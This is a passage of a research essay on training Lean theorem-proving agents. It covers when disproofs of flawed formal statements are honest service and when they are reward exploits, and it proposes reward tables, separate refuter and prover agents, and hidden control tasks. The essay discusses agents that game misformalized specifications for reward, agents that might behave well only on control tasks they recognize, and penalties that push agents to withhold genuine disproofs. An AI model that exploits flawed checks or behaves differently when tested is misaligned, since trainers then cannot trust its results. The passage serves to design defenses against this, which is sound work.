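This audit scheme is a proposal, and its main weakness is that it treats every spurious disproof as a deliberate exploit.

### When a penalty punishes honest work

An agent often can't tell whether its disproof is spurious. Suppose it is 75% confident that a disproof is genuine, and the trainer reviews everything accurately and applies a penalty of p = 4 to spurious disproofs. Submitting the disproof would earn an average reward of 0.75 · 1 − 0.25 · 4 = −0.25, so the agent does better to withhold it, and the trainer loses a disproof that was probably genuine.

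The agent may also have done what the trainer asked. If the prompt contains only the Lean line for n − 1 + 1 = n and an instruction to prove or disprove it, the correct answer is to disprove it with the counterexample n = 0. Penalizing that answer would teach the agent not to report false statements. The faulty statement would then stay in the collection and keep using computing time.

### Exploit or service?

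*Formal Conjectures* calls the detection of flawed statements "a valuable reasoning signal", and Moalla and colleagues consider h1's ability to find misformalizations as important as its proofs. This view is reasonable because an agent often has to work out what the definitions really mean to find a flaw, and a corrected statement helps everyone who uses the collection later.

The opposing concern is that an agent paid for finding flaws will look for flaws instead of doing the task, especially on research problems.

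The two views conflict less than they seem to. *Formal Conjectures* and Moalla and colleagues were discussing models that were not being trained on the disproofs they found. One can welcome a disproof from such a model and still not want to reinforce the same behaviour thousands of times. But the concern about training doesn't make every spurious disproof an offence. That depends on what the agent claims and who wrote the statement. A reasonable scheme for spurious disproofs, which nobody has yet tested as far as the published work described so far shows, would be:

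| The agent's claim | The trainer supplied the statement | The agent wrote the statement |
|---|---|---|
| "The formal statement is false" | Correct: no penalty, little or no pay | Correct but of no use: no pay |
| "The goal is impossible" | Wrong: no pay, and a penalty only if the agent could see the goal | Wrong because of the agent's own error: a penalty |
| "The statement is false and does not match the goal" | A useful report: a small fee | The agent should repair its own statement: no fee |

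An agent could avoid all penalties by always making the weakest claim, so the claim that the goal is impossible must earn the largest reward. Suppose a correct claim of impossibility earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, a confirmed defect earns 0.1, and the trainer reviews every claim. If the disproof is spurious with probability s, claiming impossibility earns 1 − 2s on average and reporting a defect earns 0.1s. The agent should claim impossibility only when s is below about 48%.

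This requires the agent to judge its own chances, which current models may do badly. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model gave itself a 61.7% chance of success on average but solved only 10.3% of the problems. The study tested the model on solving conjectures rather than judging what a disproof means, so the error might be smaller or larger here. The ratings were still of some use for ranking, since the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. A trainer could therefore use an agent's stated confidence to help choose which disproofs to review first.

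Authorship matters because an agent could otherwise be rewarded for reporting its own mistakes. The missing conditions in that study were in a list that the model had compiled itself. The model gained no reward by leaving them out, but an agent rewarded for each defect it reported would. One remedy is to lower the writer's reward for each confirmed defect, much as Wang and colleagues already lower the reward of their problem-writing model when the prover alters its problems.

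Another remedy is to have different agents prove statements and look for flaws in them. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes a project in which a "refuter" starts by assuming that a proposed statement is false, vacuous or wrong in scope. It looks for degenerate examples, missing conditions and errors at endpoints. The coordinating agent reruns any counterexample the refuter reports before changing the statement. According to the paper, the refuter was most valuable when an important statement was new. In training, the refuter could be rewarded for finding flaws and the prover only for solutions. A single model trained in both roles would still learn to find flaws, but it would get no reward for them while working as the prover.

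### Tasks with known answers

A trainer can mix in tasks with known answers to measure how often an agent is wrong when it claims a task is impossible. This is straightforward for claims without proof, like those in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*.

Checked disproofs need a different kind of control task. If a goal is true and its formal statement is faithful, no valid disproof exists, so even an agent that constantly hunts for flaws would never produce a spurious one. The controls therefore have to contain the same kinds of specification error as the other tasks. The trainer could put known theorems through its usual translation process and leave the results uncorrected. Any valid disproof of these statements would be spurious because the original theorems are true, so no reviewer would need to read it.

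Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 tasks are controls of this kind, and the agent disproves 36 of them. It also disproves 378 of the other 9,000. If it finds errors at the same rate in those tasks, about 324 of the 378 disproofs (86%) are spurious. This estimate is rough because, with only 36 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6% to 4.9%. Anywhere from about 235 to all 378 of the disproofs could therefore be spurious.

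The trainer could use tasks known to be impossible to measure the opposite error, where the agent fails to recognise a real impossibility, and to check whether penalties are making it too cautious. These tasks could be conjectures that mathematicians have refuted, or theorems with a hypothesis deleted, like those of Li and colleagues, if there is a verified counterexample.

The controls work only if the agent can't tell them apart from the other tasks. A model that recognises a textbook theorem may refrain from disproving it but still exploit errors in unfamiliar statements. Research problems may also be harder to translate than known theorems, in which case the controls would underestimate the error rate. The trainer should give no rewards or penalties on at least some of the controls, since an agent trained on all of them could learn to behave well only on familiar theorems.
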